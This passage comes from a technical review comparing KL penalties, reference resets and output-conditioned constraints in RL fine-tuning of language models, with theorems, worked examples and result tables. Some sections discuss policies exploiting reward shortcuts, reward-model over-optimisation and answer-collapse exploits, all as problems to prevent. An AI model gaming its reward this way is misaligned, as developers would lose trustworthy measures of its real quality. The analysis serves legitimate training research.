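A lower *C* means better coverage. The paper's first theorem shows that ordinary policy-gradient training can start with good coverage and lose it while the reward rises at every step.

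The proof uses a single prompt, and ε is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept. The best response earns a reward of 1 and has a starting probability of 1/6, so *C* starts at 6. A near-best response earns 1 − 3ε and has a starting probability of 1/3. The remaining half of the probability is spread over many worthless responses.

At first both good responses earn far more than average, but the near-best one is twice as common, so its logit rises about twice as fast. As the near-best response comes to dominate, the average reward approaches 1 − 3ε and the best response's advantage shrinks to about 3ε. The gradient also multiplies that small advantage by the best response's probability, which by then is tiny, so training almost stops.

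The theorem covers any ε up to 1/64, any strength of KL penalty towards the starting model (including none), and any learning rate α up to 1/5. If the policy eventually stays within ε of the best possible reward after *T* steps, then at some earlier step

$$C_\pi > \tfrac{1}{7}\, e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad T \ge \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

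The probability of the best response must at some point fall below 1 in 387 for ε = 0.001, and below 1 in 10 billion for ε = 0.0001. These results assume exact gradients and a separate logit for every response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses causes this drop.

A KL penalty towards the starting model cannot solve the problem here. The policy can finish within ε of the maximum reward only if β is below about 2.2ε. A penalty that weak pulls the policy back strongly only after the probability of the best response has fallen almost to zero. A larger β would preserve coverage, but its optimum falls short of the required reward.

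In this construction, however, a policy stuck on the near-best response loses only 3ε of reward. The theorem therefore proves that the last small improvement can take exponentially long, which is weaker than proving that training ends in a bad policy. Huang and colleagues widened the reward gap in a simulation with 102 responses. The best response had a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 1/16, another had a reward of 0.8 and an initial probability of 1/3, and the rest had a reward of 0.

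With a fixed reference and β of about 0.04, the policy first reached a reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. With β of about 1.3 and a reset every 100 steps, it needed 2,911 steps, and with a reset every ten steps, it needed 520. Ackermann and colleagues found the opposite, that less frequent resets worked better. The difference may be because the simulated reward here has no errors for longer stages to correct.

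This simulation is the paper's only experiment. Huang and colleagues did not train a language model, so they have not shown how often real runs lose coverage this way.

### What the guarantee for resets requires

Their second main theorem concerns a sequence of *T* stages, each with the same β and each starting from a reset. It requires the policy at the end of every stage to be very close to that stage's exact optimum. If *C* is the starting model's coverage, the reverse KL between the two may be at most

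$$\frac{1}{64\, C\, T^2 \ln(eT)}$$

The final policy then falls short of the maximum reward by at most β ln(2*C*)/*T*. For most prompts, every policy along the way gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model did. Good responses therefore stay frequent enough to sample, and the policy can approach the maximum reward even under a strong penalty.

With *C* = 10, β = 1 and 20 stages, the guaranteed shortfall is 0.15 and the coverage guarantee holds for at least 75% of prompts. The permitted error per stage is only about one millionth of a nat, because errors compound from stage to stage. No one trains a language model to that precision. Huang and colleagues note that common practice is to take only one to four gradient steps on each batch.

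They also prove that simplified versions of PPO can meet the requirement with a number of samples that grows in proportion to *C* and to 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, where a fixed reference could need exponentially many steps. For the version without clipping, this holds when the model's features are frozen, training adjusts only a linear layer on top of them, and the reward is linear in the same features. Each response counts as a single action. Fine-tuning a whole language model token by token satisfies none of these conditions.

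In this analysis, the penalty keeps each stage easy to solve, and clipping reduces the number of samples needed when probability ratios become large. Whether clipping alone can preserve coverage remains open.

The theory also does not explain the summarisation results. It concerns how fast the training reward reaches its maximum, whereas Ackermann and colleagues found a difference in gold reward between policies with similar training reward. It does not describe the Nvidia run well either, because its recommendation is a strong penalty with many resets, and Nvidia used an extremely weak penalty with a handful of resets.

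### References that move continuously

In the extreme case, a developer can reset the reference model before every batch, which makes π<sub>ref</sub> the same as π<sub>old</sub>, the policy that generated the batch. The KL penalty then limits the size of each update but not the total drift.

Some algorithms do this without an explicit penalty. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for instance, used a squared loss of roughly the form

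$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)\right)^2$$

where r̄ is the average reward for the prompt. The loss is smallest when each response's log probability has changed by its above-average or below-average reward divided by β. A larger β therefore asks for a smaller change. Fresh samples alone do not make a reference move, however. As Huang and colleagues point out, online versions of DPO generate new responses from the current policy but still compare it with the original model.

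*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) instead uses an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters as its reference, so the reference lags behind the policy. In an idealized case where averaging parameters also averages log probabilities, and the reference moves a fraction μ of the way to each new optimum, each update shifts the reference by μ*r*/β in log probability. With μ = 0.1, fifty updates move it as far as five full resets. Averaging makes the movement smoother but does not limit how far the reference can go.

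### Keeping the original model as a second reference

A penalty towards both the original model and the current one does set such a limit. Let β<sub>0</sub> be the coefficient for the original model and β<sub>1</sub> the coefficient for the latest reset. The best policy in stage *t* + 1 is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{\beta_0/(\beta_0+\beta_1)}\; \pi_t(y)^{\beta_1/(\beta_0+\beta_1)}\; e^{r(y)/(\beta_0+\beta_1)}$$

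The second penalty slows convergence, but repeating this still leads to the ordinary optimum with coefficient β<sub>0</sub>, because the pull towards the latest policy disappears once the policy stops changing.

For the problem that the original model solves 10% of the time, setting β<sub>0</sub> = 0.2 and β<sub>1</sub> = 0.8 raises the success rate to 23% after one stage, 76% after five and 94% after twenty, where it levels off. With β = 1 and resets alone, the success rate reached 94% after five stages and would have continued towards 100%. The limit has the same drawback as any fixed reference, since β<sub>0</sub> still determines which rare solutions the policy can make common.

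The original model can also supply samples instead of a penalty, as when *ARMOR* added a correct reference response to every group. In the earlier example, the first step that the policy had almost abandoned would then appear in about 30% of groups instead of one in 625, if that step leads to correct answers as often as the alternatives do. This would give the policy regular chances to relearn it.

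### Exploits that become part of the reference

After each reset, the KL penalty no longer counts earlier drift, useful or harmful. In the earlier example of a shortcut that fails on many new problems, a single stage at β = 1 raises the shortcut's use only from 10% to 13%, which looks safe. After ten stages the policy uses the shortcut 69% of the time, and after twenty 98%, although no single stage has a large KL divergence.

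The damage can outlast the faulty reward. Suppose the developer corrects the reward after ten stages, so that the shortcut now earns 0.4 on average and the sound method 0.6. With the original model as reference, the best policy at β = 1 would use the shortcut 8% of the time. With the latest policy as reference, it would still do so 65% of the time, because the penalty, which was meant to prevent the shortcut, now discourages moving away from it.

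Resetting the reference model makes it harder to recover methods that the policy has dropped. While the original model remains the reference, a forward-KL penalty still favours those methods. After a reset, the reference model has dropped them too, so responses sampled from it will rarely contain them.

The effect of a reset therefore depends heavily on which copy of the policy becomes the new reference. If a developer resets the reference because validation scores are falling, copying the current policy can preserve the fall, so an earlier checkpoint may be the better choice. But a good checkpoint is not enough by itself, since *ARMOR* used its best checkpoint as the reference and accuracy still declined at the smaller coefficients.

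Ackermann and colleagues' measurements suggest that late resets are less risky than this argument implies, at least with a reward model, because the reward model had become more accurate by the end of each stage. They could verify this because they had a gold model for comparison. A developer without one can keep the original model for measurement after removing it from the penalty, and test earlier skills before each reset.

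## Changing the measure of drift and the tokens it covers

Instead of replacing the reference model through a reset, a developer can change how they measure drift from it, by capping the penalty, reversing the direction of the KL divergence or exempting some tokens. These changes are meant to let the policy learn something new without loosening the constraint on everything else.

### The charge on rare tokens

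For each token the policy samples, the reverse KL penalty is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that token to the reference model's. The table compares this penalty with a capped alternative for a token to which the policy gives a probability of 0.5.

| Reference probability | Reverse KL (nats) | Capped version (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 3.91 | 0.22 |
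| 0.001 | 6.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 13.12 | 0.22 |

Under reverse KL, every tenfold fall in a token's reference probability adds 2.3 nats to its penalty, with no upper limit. The penalty is therefore largest for tokens that the reference model almost never produces, including any that would begin a new and better method.

*CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this penalty overwhelms the reward. At the paper's coefficient of β = 0.04, that would be unusual for a single token, because the penalty offsets an advantage of 1 only when the policy's probability for the token is about 70 billion times the reference model's. But the advantages shrink as the policy improves, while the penalty remains, so a moderate penalty can still stop a useful token from becoming common.

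The problem is worse in robot control, where policies often choose actions from a normal distribution. For these policies, the KL penalty grows with the inverse of the reference policy's variance. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reduced a reference policy's variance without changing its average action. As the variance approached zero, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded and performance suffered.

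### CARE-RFT's capped penalty

CARE-RFT replaces reverse KL with skew reverse KL, which compares the policy with a mixture of itself and the reference model:

$$\sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\alpha\,\pi_\theta(y_t) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

Each probability depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The mixture always contains at least a fraction α of the policy's own probability, so the penalty on a sampled token cannot exceed ln(1/α). With α = 0.8, the value used in the main experiments and in the table above, this limit is 0.22 nats. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary reverse KL.

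Li, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on the MATH problem set and then tested three things. For reasoning, they counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts was correct. For factuality, they used TruthfulQA and SelfAware, a test that includes unanswerable questions. For calibration, they sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and took the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The results with GRPO were:

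| Model and penalty | MATH | TruthfulQA | SelfAware | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before RL | 41.0% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 0.102 |
| 3B, no penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 24.9% | 0.210 |
| 3B, reverse KL | 51.0% | 48.0% | 35.1% | 0.125 |
| 3B, CARE-RFT | 60.0% | 46.5% | 35.5% | 0.132 |
| 7B, before RL | 49.8% | 56.4% | 51.2% | 0.089 |
| 7B, no penalty | 72.4% | 41.2% | 35.3% | 0.145 |
| 7B, reverse KL | 60.2% | 57.6% | 49.1% | 0.095 |
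| 7B, CARE-RFT | 69.9% | 55.7% | 49.5% | 0.086 |

Reverse KL protected factuality but reduced the gain in mathematics by about half, while CARE-RFT kept most of the factuality and most of the gain. The same pattern held with DAPO and with GSPO, an algorithm that works with whole responses instead of single tokens.

A separate experiment on the 3B model suggests that the damage to factuality comes more from training on incorrect responses than on correct ones. When the researchers trained only on correct responses without a penalty, the TruthfulQA score fell to 37.9%. When they trained only on incorrect responses, it fell to 31%, and the MATH score fell to 29%. Training on an incorrect response lowers the probability of every token in it, including grammatical and factually correct ones. Qi and colleagues likewise traced instability to a few updates that sharply lowered the probability of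 tokens in poorly rewarded responses.

CARE-RFT is meant to address this by resisting falls in probability more than rises. The paper describes the resistance to falls as unbounded, which is true of the gradient on a sampled token. But the total penalty stays small because the policy rarely samples a token whose probability it has reduced to nearly zero. If the reference model gives two tokens equal probability and the policy reduces one to zero, the penalty is 0.69 nats under reverse KL and only 0.11 under the skew version.

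The skew penalty is also much weaker than reverse KL. Close to the reference model, it is approximately (1 − α)² times reverse KL. With α = 0.8, that factor is 0.04, so a skew penalty with β = 0.04 is about as strong as reverse KL with β = 0.0016. Li, Cao and colleagues used β = 0.04 for both penalties, so the weaker constraint could explain some of the gain in mathematics. A run with ordinary reverse KL at β = 0.0016 would help separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength.

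Even a very weak penalty seems to protect factuality. Raising α to 0.9 makes the penalty about a hundred times weaker than reverse KL near the reference model, yet the TruthfulQA score stayed at 45.8%, compared with 35.0% without a penalty.

### Narrow optima under either direction

Researchers often describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning it settles on one group of good responses, and forward KL as mass-covering. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this intuition comes from a different problem, fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. The curve cannot match both peaks, and the direction of the KL divergence determines which error results. A distribution flexible enough to match both peaks will do so under either direction.

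In RL, the direction also changes the target itself. With a forward-KL penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. As with the reverse-KL optimum, two responses with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives one correct solution, A, 15% of the time and another, B, 1% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, and all other responses are wrong and earn 0.

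| Penalty | Best probability of A | Best probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 15% | 1% |
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 32% | 2.1% |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 38% | 2.5% |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 94% | 6.2% |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 86% | 5.7% |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.001 | 94% | 6.2% |
| Forward KL, β = 0.001 | 94% | 6.2% |

A is 15 times as likely as B in every row. Weakening the penalty makes correct answers more common but leaves this ratio unchanged, even if the policy explores perfectly. GX-Chen and colleagues call such an optimum unimodal because they require every high-reward response to have a high probability before they call it multimodal. That standard is demanding, since B still becomes six times as common as it was and the policy keeps all the variety among correct answers that the reference model had.

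Unequal rewards can narrow the optimum much more. In one of their examples, a familiar response gets a reward of 0.75, while a response that is about 6.7 times rarer gets 1. Under reverse KL, the best policy makes the two equally likely at β ≈ 0.13. The familiar response is more likely above that value, and the better one is more likely below it. By β = 0.01 the better response is about ten billion times as likely, so only a narrow range of coefficients keeps both reasonably likely.

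Forward KL also concentrates on the best option when the penalty is weak, but less severely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a bound for a policy that chooses among several strategies. If every other strategy earns at least Δ less than the best one, their combined share under the forward-KL optimum is at most

$$\frac{\beta\,(1 - \nu)}{\Delta}$$

where ν is the best strategy's share under the reference model. With ν = 10%, Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the other strategies keep at most 0.9%. If they all earn exactly 0.1 less, reverse KL leaves them about 3 × 10<sup>−43</sup>, and no run would ever sample them again. At 0.9%, a group of 16 responses still contains one of them about 13% of the time. Direction therefore matters a good deal when rewards differ, even though neither optimum is evenly spread.

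### Changing the reward to preserve variety

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the target by adjusting the rewards of good responses. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good response *z* in a batch that the reference model finds most likely. It then gives every good response *y* the reward

$$r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

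In the example with A and B, β = 0.1 gives B a bonus of 0.27, which is exactly enough to make the two equally likely under reverse KL. At β = 0.001 the bonus would be only 0.0027, which might be hard to distinguish from noise during training. Adding such bonuses reportedly improves the quality and variety of output from both language models and models that design molecules. *SAGE* (2026) has a similar aim but reshapes the reference distribution to bring out reasoning that the reference model rarely produces.

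Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the collapse to the reward term and treat the KL penalty as only opposing it. Their argument concerns the course of training, during which the more common of two equally good responses gains probability faster. In the earlier example, the ratio between two correct responses had reached 24:1 by the time wrong answers fell to 1%. If training continued until wrong answers fell to 0.01%, the ratio would reach about 230:1. Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence as exponential, but with equal rewards it slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages shrink.

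The remedy divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. If 15 of 16 correct responses reach outcome A and one reaches B, each A response receives a reward of 1.07 and the B response receives 16. On a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO converged on one of them, while the corrected version covered all four. The method needs a rule for which responses count as the same outcome. A rule that compares only final answers cannot preserve different methods of solving a problem that has one correct answer.

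### Rehearsing the reference model's responses

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) view forward KL more favourably in *The Choice of Divergence*. Before training, they sample eight responses to each prompt from the initial model and separate the prompts it nearly always answers correctly from the rest. They train the policy only to stay close to the initial model on these mastered prompts, and use the reward with clipping and no KL penalty on the harder ones.

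One version of the method uses forward KL on stored responses from the initial model, so the model rehearses what it could already do. Another uses Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Both versions use stored responses, so neither has to run the reference model during training.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Bird dataset to write database queries. They also tested it on Spider, another database-query dataset, and on mathematics, which was not part of the training. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The first column counts only the model's most likely answer, while the others count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds.

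| Method | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without KL | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL on mastered prompts | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS on mastered prompts | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

All four methods improved single-attempt results on Bird but lost some of the variety in answers that helps when the model gets 16 attempts. Forward and reverse KL did equally well on Bird. The methods differed much more outside the training data, where reverse KL did worse in mathematics than training with no penalty.

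The new method's improvement over the reverse-KL baseline may not come mainly from the direction of the divergence, since the two also differ in how they treat mastered prompts and use stored responses. Li, Zhou and colleagues also tried α-divergences, which lie between the two directions. The variant closest to reverse KL averaged 57.9% in mathematics, closing about three-quarters of the gap between the reverse-KL baseline and forward KL. This suggests that rehearsal on mastered prompts accounts for much of the improvement.

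The choice of rehearsal prompts involved a trade-off between the single-answer score and the score over 16 attempts. When the researchers rehearsed only the 692 prompts that the initial model solved in all eight attempts, about 8% of the data, the policy scored 61.4% on Bird with one answer and 73.5% with 16 attempts. When they used every prompt for both rehearsal and reward training, the score over 16 attempts rose to 76.6%, higher than before RL, but the single-answer score fell to 57.4%, lower than for GRPO without a penalty.

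Reverse KL sometimes works better than forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which uses the KL divergence to decide how much credit each token receives, found this when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. The paper attributes this to forward KL keeping entropy higher than mathematical reasoning needs.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The results of GX-Chen and colleagues are compatible with those of Li, Zhou and colleagues because they concern different objectives. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the best policy when reward and penalty apply to the same prompt. In *The Choice of Divergence*, the mastered prompts carry no reward, so the best policy on them matches the stored distribution whichever divergence the developer uses. The advantage of rehearsal must therefore come from how training proceeds. Stored responses continue to include methods that the policy has stopped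 sampling, while a penalty computed on the policy's own samples rarely covers those methods.

When correct answers earn equal rewards, the optimum of the reverse-KL objective does not collapse onto a single likely solution. This contradicts Li, Zhou and colleagues, who say that reverse KL in theory forces a policy towards one. A finite training run may still lose solutions, but that does not show that the objective requires the loss. Forward KL is a reasonable choice for retaining what the reference model already does often, but it will not by itself make a rare correct method as common as a familiar one.

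### Freeing tokens where the reference model is unsure

The methods so far apply one rule to every token in a response. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* instead weakens the penalty where the reference model is uncertain. It multiplies each token's charge by

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max} - H_t}{H_{\max}}\right)^{m}$$

where *H<sub>t</sub>* is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, *H*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible entropy and *m* is an exponent that the developer chooses. The fraction in brackets measures certainty and equals 1 when the reference model has no doubt about the next token. With *m* = 150, the value in the main comparison, a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty. At 0.99 it keeps 22%, and at 0.90 almost nothing.

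The researchers first taught a small GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step. They then used RL to teach it eight-digit addition, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Most of the working followed the familiar pattern, but a mistake at any of a few critical tokens almost always led to a wrong answer. For example, the model had to write a comma and continue copying digits where its earlier training favoured closing the bracket. The model was less certain at the critical tokens, by 0.13 on the certainty scale, so the new rule removed nearly all of the penalty there.

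The policy with the weighted penalty learned significantly better than the one with the standard penalty. Its probability of choosing correctly at the critical tokens rose and stayed high, while under the standard penalty that probability often fell back to its starting value.

However, the standard penalty was a weak baseline because its coefficient was high, at 5. The model started with 69% accuracy on sums with mixed lengths. If training used the raw reward, the best policy under that penalty could raise this success rate only to 73%. A smaller coefficient might have given much of the same benefit without singling out any tokens.

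A sweep over the exponent gives some evidence that the penalty on the other tokens was useful. Averaged over nine random seeds, exponents from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the standard penalty, though with wide error margins. Performance dropped sharply at 10,000, where even a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps less than 0.01% of its penalty, so the run was almost unconstrained. The suitable range depends on how confident the reference model is, and a large language model is uncertain in many more ways than a model that only adds numbers.

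### Sorting tokens by role or position

Wang and colleagues proposed dual-token constraints in 2025. These keep the policy close to the reference model on tokens presumed to express knowledge and give it more freedom on tokens presumed to direct the reasoning. The method again uses entropy to separate the two, treating high-entropy tokens as reasoning and low-entropy tokens as knowledge. This is meant to let the policy learn when to check its work or try another approach without disturbing the factual knowledge it relies on.

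*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) selects tokens by their position in the response. It trains a model without known answers by rewarding responses whose final answer matches the most common one in their group. A policy can exploit this reward by always giving the same answer, whatever its reasoning. The method therefore removes both the reward signal and the KL penalty from the final-answer tokens, so training acts only on the reasoning before them.

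The paper argues that the remaining penalty prevents the policy from collapsing the reasoning instead, because the KL divergence grows with the length of the response. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on β. If the policy changes 100 tokens and each adds 0.5 nats, the total is 50 nats. At β = 0.001, that subtracts only 0.05 from the reward, which a small rise in agreement could offset.

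### Uncertainty as a stand-in for quality

Uncertainty and token type are only indirect signs of whether a change is good. A reference model may be uncertain because several wordings would work equally well, in which case loosening the constraint on that token gains nothing. It may also be uncertain about a fact. If it splits its probability between two cities when naming a country's capital, an entropy rule classes the city's name as a reasoning token and loosens the constraint where the model's knowledge is fragile.

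CARE-RFT has a related weakness. It caps the penalty on any token that the policy has made much more likely, whether that token begins a sound proof or an exploit of the reward model. The reward affects the penalty only indirectly, through the policy's confidence.

The opposite error occurs when the reference model is confident and wrong. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* acknowledges that its method does not address this case. Suppose the reference model gives the correct next token a probability of one in 10,000, with a certainty of 0.999, and the policy has raised that probability to one half. Even after the weighting, the penalty is 7.3 nats each time the policy samples the token. At the experiment's coefficient of 5, this subtracts about 37 from the reward, while a correct answer adds 1.

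## Constraints that depend on the quality of the output

During training, a reward model or verifier already scores every finished response, and this score indicates quality more directly than a token's uncertainty or position. The score can also be used to decide where the constraint applies. An output-conditioned constraint might leave good responses alone and correct bad ones, or preserve the variety of right answers while letting wrong ones disappear.

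### Correcting the policy's own answers

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, propose a constraint that acts only when an answer needs repair. Their method replaces the KL penalty with four steps:

1. The policy answers a prompt as usual.
2. The reference model receives the prompt and the answer. Its instructions are to copy a sound answer word for word and otherwise to correct it with as few changes as possible.
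3. The reward function scores the refined answer. The method discards it unless it scores strictly higher than the original.
4. A cross-entropy term trains the policy towards the refined answers that remain.

For a response *y* and its refined version *y*′, the cross-entropy term is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{\min(|y|,\,|y'|)} \log \pi_\theta(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t}) \qquad \text{if } r(x,y') > r(x,y)$$

and a coefficient η sets its weight. The reference model never changes, but its corrections start from the policy's latest answer, so the target moves as the policy does. Ma and colleagues call this a dynamic constraint and contrast it with a KL penalty, which always pulls towards the same place.

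The filter in the third step determines when the constraint applies. An exact copy of a good answer earns the same reward as the original and fails the test, so the constraint does not apply to good answers. It also does not apply to bad answers that the reference model cannot improve.

It is less clear how the cross-entropy term enters training. The abstract describes a supervised loss, which would directly raise the probability of each refined token. The method section instead adds the term to the reward at each position, which can make the policy's own token less likely but does not directly make the refined token more likely. The term also compares unrelated tokens after a correction inserts or deletes something, because later positions in the two programs no longer match. As printed, the term has the wrong sign, since it raises the reward when the refined token is improbable, but this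 is probably an error in the text.

### Training curves with PPO

Ma and colleagues first used PPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two tasks. One used 179,000 general prompts, and a reward model scored the responses. The other used APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, half of them for training, with a reward based on compiling the program and running unit tests. They compared the refiner against a KL penalty and against no constraint.

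Without a constraint, the reward rose at first and then dropped suddenly while the KL divergence rose sharply. With the KL penalty, both reward and divergence levelled off early. With the refiner, both kept rising to the end of training, and the cross-entropy between the policy and the refined answers stayed low.

The conditions favoured this result. Ma and colleagues raised the learning rate until training with a KL penalty at its default coefficient began to collapse. They then tuned the coefficient until that run balanced stability and reward, and gave the refiner the same settings. This is a reasonable test of their hypothesis that a fixed penalty hinders training once the policy has to move far, but it does not show how the two methods compare when each has its own best learning rate. The rate they arrived at, 10<sup>−6</sup>, is at least ordinary for RL on language models.

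The programming run's listed KL coefficient is 0.0001, so even 1,000 nats of drift would lower the reward by only 0.1. For comparison, a program that passes every test receives 1 and one that fails to compile receives −1. A penalty this small hardly changes the best policy, so the plateau must have some other cause.

The curves for the general prompts do not show whether the answers got better. Gao and colleagues also observed a steadily rising reward-model score and a steadily growing KL divergence while true quality was falling. Human ratings or a separate judge would be needed to tell improvement from over-optimisation.

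### The code benchmarks

The second experiment used DAPO with the refiner to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a programming model, on the APPS training problems. The tests were HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, and their stricter versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt, along with the scores that Qwen, the model's developer, published for the same model in the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024).

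| | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL, Qwen's figures | 70.7 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 59.4 | 66.5 |
| Before RL, Ma and colleagues' figures | 12.8 | 11.6 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 25.2 |
| DAPO | 18.0 | 15.9 | 39.4 | 43.9 | 29.3 |
| DAPO with the refiner | 20.7 | 19.9 | 44.4 | 46.8 | 33.0 |

Ma and colleagues' method scores 3.7 points higher than DAPO, a gain of about 13%. They write that it outperforms DAPO by 30.8% on average, but that figure is its gain over the untrained model. On HumanEval, which has 164 tasks, the two trained models differ by four or five tasks.

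The gap between the first two rows is much larger than any gain from training. Qwen reports that the untrained model solves 70.7% of HumanEval, more than three times the score of the best trained model in the comparison. The two teams used different evaluation software, and a mismatch in the prompt format or in how the software extracts code from a response can make a correct program count as a failure. If that happened here, training could raise the score by teaching the model a format that the software accepts. One of the paper's examples fits this explanation, since the refined answer restores a missing label that marks the code as Python. The results therefore support the claim that the refiner helped under this evaluation, but they are weak evidence that it made the model better at programming.

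It is also unclear whether the DAPO baseline used a KL penalty. DAPO as published has none, but the hyperparameter table lists a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the DAPO run, ten times the value in DeepSeek-R1, and the discussion of the results attributes DAPO's lower reward to static regularisation. If the penalty was active, the experiment compared the refiner with DAPO plus a fairly strong KL penalty and did not include DAPO in its usual form. The listed coefficient may instead be a default that had no effect. The weight of the refiner's own term is unclear too, since the ablation study selects η = 0.001 but the table lists 0.0001.

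Training with the refiner also took 48% longer than with DAPO (26.3 hours versus 17.8 on four GPUs). In 26.3 hours, DAPO could have run for about 220 steps instead of 150, or sampled more responses per prompt.

In the ablations, a larger η made the reward rise faster early on, but the responses in each group became more alike and the final reward was lower. Without the filter, the refiner increasingly made answers worse, because a stronger policy leaves less for the reference model to fix. The share of responses that the refiner improved fell to less than 10% during training.

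Ma and colleagues welcome this decline as a constraint that relaxes when the policy no longer needs it. But the decline depends on what the reference model can repair, and some outputs may need repairs it cannot make. Over-optimisation usually sets in late, when the refiner seldom intervenes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the reference model's skill, and that it is difficult to correct a long chain of reasoning while keeping it coherent. They suggest refining long outputs in blocks.

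### Constraint or extra supervision

On APPS, the refiner's prompt includes the reward for the policy's program and explains the scoring. A program receives −1 if it fails to compile, −0.6 if it crashes, and otherwise −0.3 plus 1.3 times the fraction of tests it passes. The reference model is instructed to copy any program with a reward of 1 and to repair the rest. The unit tests, rather than the reference model, therefore determine whether the output has degenerated.

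This looks more like a second attempt at the problem than a constraint. The reference model revises a failed program using a hint about how it failed, the tests check the revision, and the policy trains on it if it improves the score. In one of the paper's examples, the original program is coherent but contains an indexing error, and the correction raises its reward from −0.3 to 1. A constraint against incoherent text would give no reason to change that program.

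Extra attempts can be very useful when the policy rarely samples a correct answer. Suppose all eight programs in a group fail, and the refiner can repair one failure in ten. The group then yields at least one working program 57% of the time, whereas ordinary RL would get none. In that case, the method would be loosening the limit set by sampling, and its success would be little evidence about the limit set by a KL penalty. *ARMOR* adds a correct reference response to each group, so its results are ambiguous in the same way.

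Three control runs would help separate the two explanations. The first would use DAPO without a KL penalty. The second would give DAPO the same number of additional checked programs, written by the reference model from scratch. The third would keep the refiner but remove the reward from its prompt. If the second run performed as well as the refiner, most of the gain would come from extra supervision.

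The PPO curves suggest that the refiner has some stabilising effect, since the run without a constraint collapsed and the run with the refiner did not. This does not necessarily mean that the refiner acts as a constraint, because training on well-formed examples can itself stabilise a policy.

### Preserving the mix of right answers

The method in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, correctness-conditioned KL regularisation (CoKL), keeps a KL divergence but narrows what it covers. As before, *q* and *z* are the reference model's and the policy's chances of answering a prompt correctly. Let π<sup>+</sup> be a model's distribution over right answers only, rescaled to sum to 1, and π<sup>−</sup> the same for wrong answers. The three parts of the forward KL are then:

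$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \underbrace{q \ln\frac{q}{z} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-z}}_{\text{chance of being right}} + \underbrace{q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+ \,\|\, \pi_\theta^+)}_{\text{mix of right answers}} + \underbrace{(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^- \,\|\, \pi_\theta^-)}_{\text{mix of wrong answers}}$$

The first part opposes any change in the success rate, including an improvement. The last part keeps the policy making the same mistakes in the same proportions. CoKL drops both and constrains only the mix of right answers, without the weight *q*:

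$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+ \,\|\, \pi_\theta^+)$$

Suppose a prompt has two right answers, A and B, and two wrong ones, C and D. The reference model answers A 15% of the time, B 5%, C 60% and D 20%, so it is right 20% of the time. Each of the policies below is right 80% of the time.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Full forward KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
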